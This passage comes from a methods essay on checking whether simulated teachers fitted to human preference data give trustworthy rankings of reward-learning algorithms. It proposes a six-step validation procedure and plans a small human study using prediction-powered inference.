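The two teachers differ most where the log has no data. An algorithm that queries pairs with uncertain predictions will probably query many close pairs, so it would get less noisy labels from the cube-root teacher. If it ranks first under both teachers, its lead does not depend on which of them is right. If it ranks first under only one, the result depends on which teacher answers more like people. The log can't show this, but about 140 human answers on pairs with a gap of 0.1 usually would.

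A ranking doesn't need to hold under teachers that fit the data clearly worse than others. In Knox and colleagues' delivery game, the return model predicted people's answers clearly worse than the regret model did, so a ranking that changed under the return model would be little reason for concern.

### A procedure for testing a fitted teacher

Nobody seems to have carried out all of the following steps in a reward-learning benchmark.

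1. **Hold out people, training stages and algorithms.** The researcher fits the teacher without some of the participants and then predicts their answers. They do the same with clips from late in training, and with clips produced by an algorithm that the fitting data left out. Holding out random answers is an easier test, because the same people and very similar clips can appear on both sides of the split.

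2. **Report calibration on the held-out choices.** When the teacher gives a clip an 80% chance of being preferred, people should prefer it about 80% of the time. The researcher should check this separately for easy and hard pairs, early and late clips, and each algorithm, since opposite errors can cancel in the total. With 100 answers in a group, an observed rate of 80% has a standard error of 4 percentage points.

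3. **Draw many teachers from the fitted uncertainty.** One way is to draw a new sample of participants from the log, allowing repeats, and fit the teacher again. After 20 rounds, the researcher has 20 plausible teachers. If the standard error of β is 0.25 around an estimate of 1.39, most of them will have values between 0.9 and 1.9. Every algorithm should learn from the same 20 teachers.

4. **Repeat the ranking with other model families.** These should fit the held-out answers about as well as the original teacher, as in the cube-root example.

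5. **Report how often the ranking changes.** For each pair of algorithms, the researcher gives the share of teachers under which one beats the other. A result of 12 out of 20 leaves the order unresolved. A result of 19 out of 20 is stable, but it doesn't mean that people would agree with a probability of 95%, because all the teachers may share an error.

6. **Confirm close results with a small human study.** The participants should be people whose answers the researcher did not use for fitting.

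People's inconsistency limits how accurate the predictions in the second step can be. *PRISM-X* (2026), which compared how people and simulated users ranked language models, also turned each person's ratings into a ranking and compared it with the ranking that person gave directly. The two rankings agreed with an average τ of only 0.57, and simulated users agreed with individual people even less. A teacher that predicts single choices imperfectly may therefore be close to the best possible, so the researcher should report people's consistency alongside the teacher's accuracy.

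The third step can require many training runs. Ten runs with each of 20 teachers makes 200 per algorithm and task, whereas B-Pref used ten. A smaller design uses a new teacher for each of the usual ten runs. The final scores then reflect both differences between teachers and chance in training, but researchers can't tell which of the two caused a change in the ranking.

The next table shows which steps researchers have tried in reward learning and which come from elsewhere.

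| Step | Use so far |
|---|---|
| Held-out people, stages and algorithms | Partly tried. Knox and colleagues held out answers. Teegavarapu and colleagues fitted intervention timing to one algorithm's runs and used it with six algorithms. |
| Calibration | Borrowed from statistics. Reward-learning papers more often report accuracy or average loss. |
| Many teachers from the fitted uncertainty | Borrowed from statistics. Kim and colleagues vary noise set by hand instead. |
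| Other model families | Partly tried. Knox and colleagues swapped teachers in simulation. Teegavarapu and colleagues compared three timing models, but two fitted people clearly worse. |
| How often the ranking changes | Mostly borrowed. AlpacaFarm and Teegavarapu and colleagues report rank correlations, but not the share of plausible teachers that support each result. |
| Small human study | Tried, including by Teegavarapu and colleagues with four people, but often for only one algorithm. |

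Another simple check for the fifth step comes from search research. In *SIMEVAL-IR*, Zerhoudi combined the rankings from several simulated users and then left out one user at a time. The top system never changed, but systems in the middle of the ranking moved noticeably. A robotics benchmark could also report how its rankings change when each teacher is left out.

### Planning the human study

Even a small test with humans would improve on much of the literature. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* cites a review of preference-based reinforcement learning from 2012 to 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed algorithms with people other than their authors.

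A small study can reliably detect only fairly large differences between algorithms. If an algorithm's final score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, seven human-trained runs per algorithm give a researcher about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 15 points. Detecting a 5-point difference with the same reliability takes about 63 runs per algorithm. For most close results, the researcher may have to report that the order is unknown.

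The study should also include at least one comparison that all the teachers agree on, preferably between algorithms that work in very different ways. Testing only the disputed comparisons would miss errors that all the teachers share.

Simulated runs can make a small human study more precise. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a few real robot trials with many simulated ones through a method called prediction-powered inference. Applied to teachers, the method would require n paired runs, in which an algorithm trains once with people and once with the fitted teacher, plus N further runs with the fitted teacher alone. The estimated score with people is

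$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}f_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i-f_i)$$

Here f is a score after training with the fitted teacher and h is a score after training with people. The first average is precise but possibly biased, and the second estimates the bias. If the algorithm averages 70 over 200 simulated runs but scores 6 points lower with people in the paired runs, the corrected estimate is 64.

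The gain depends on how strongly the paired scores correlate. With a standard deviation of 10 points for both kinds of run, ten human runs alone give a standard error of 3.2. Adding the simulated runs reduces it to 2.1 if the correlation is 0.8, but brings no benefit if the correlation is 0.5. The method suits robot policy evaluation because both trials can test the same finished policy in the same situation. In reward learning, one different label early in training can lead two runs to different behaviour, so the correlation may be much weaker. A researcher could estimate the correlation from a pilot study before relying on the correction.
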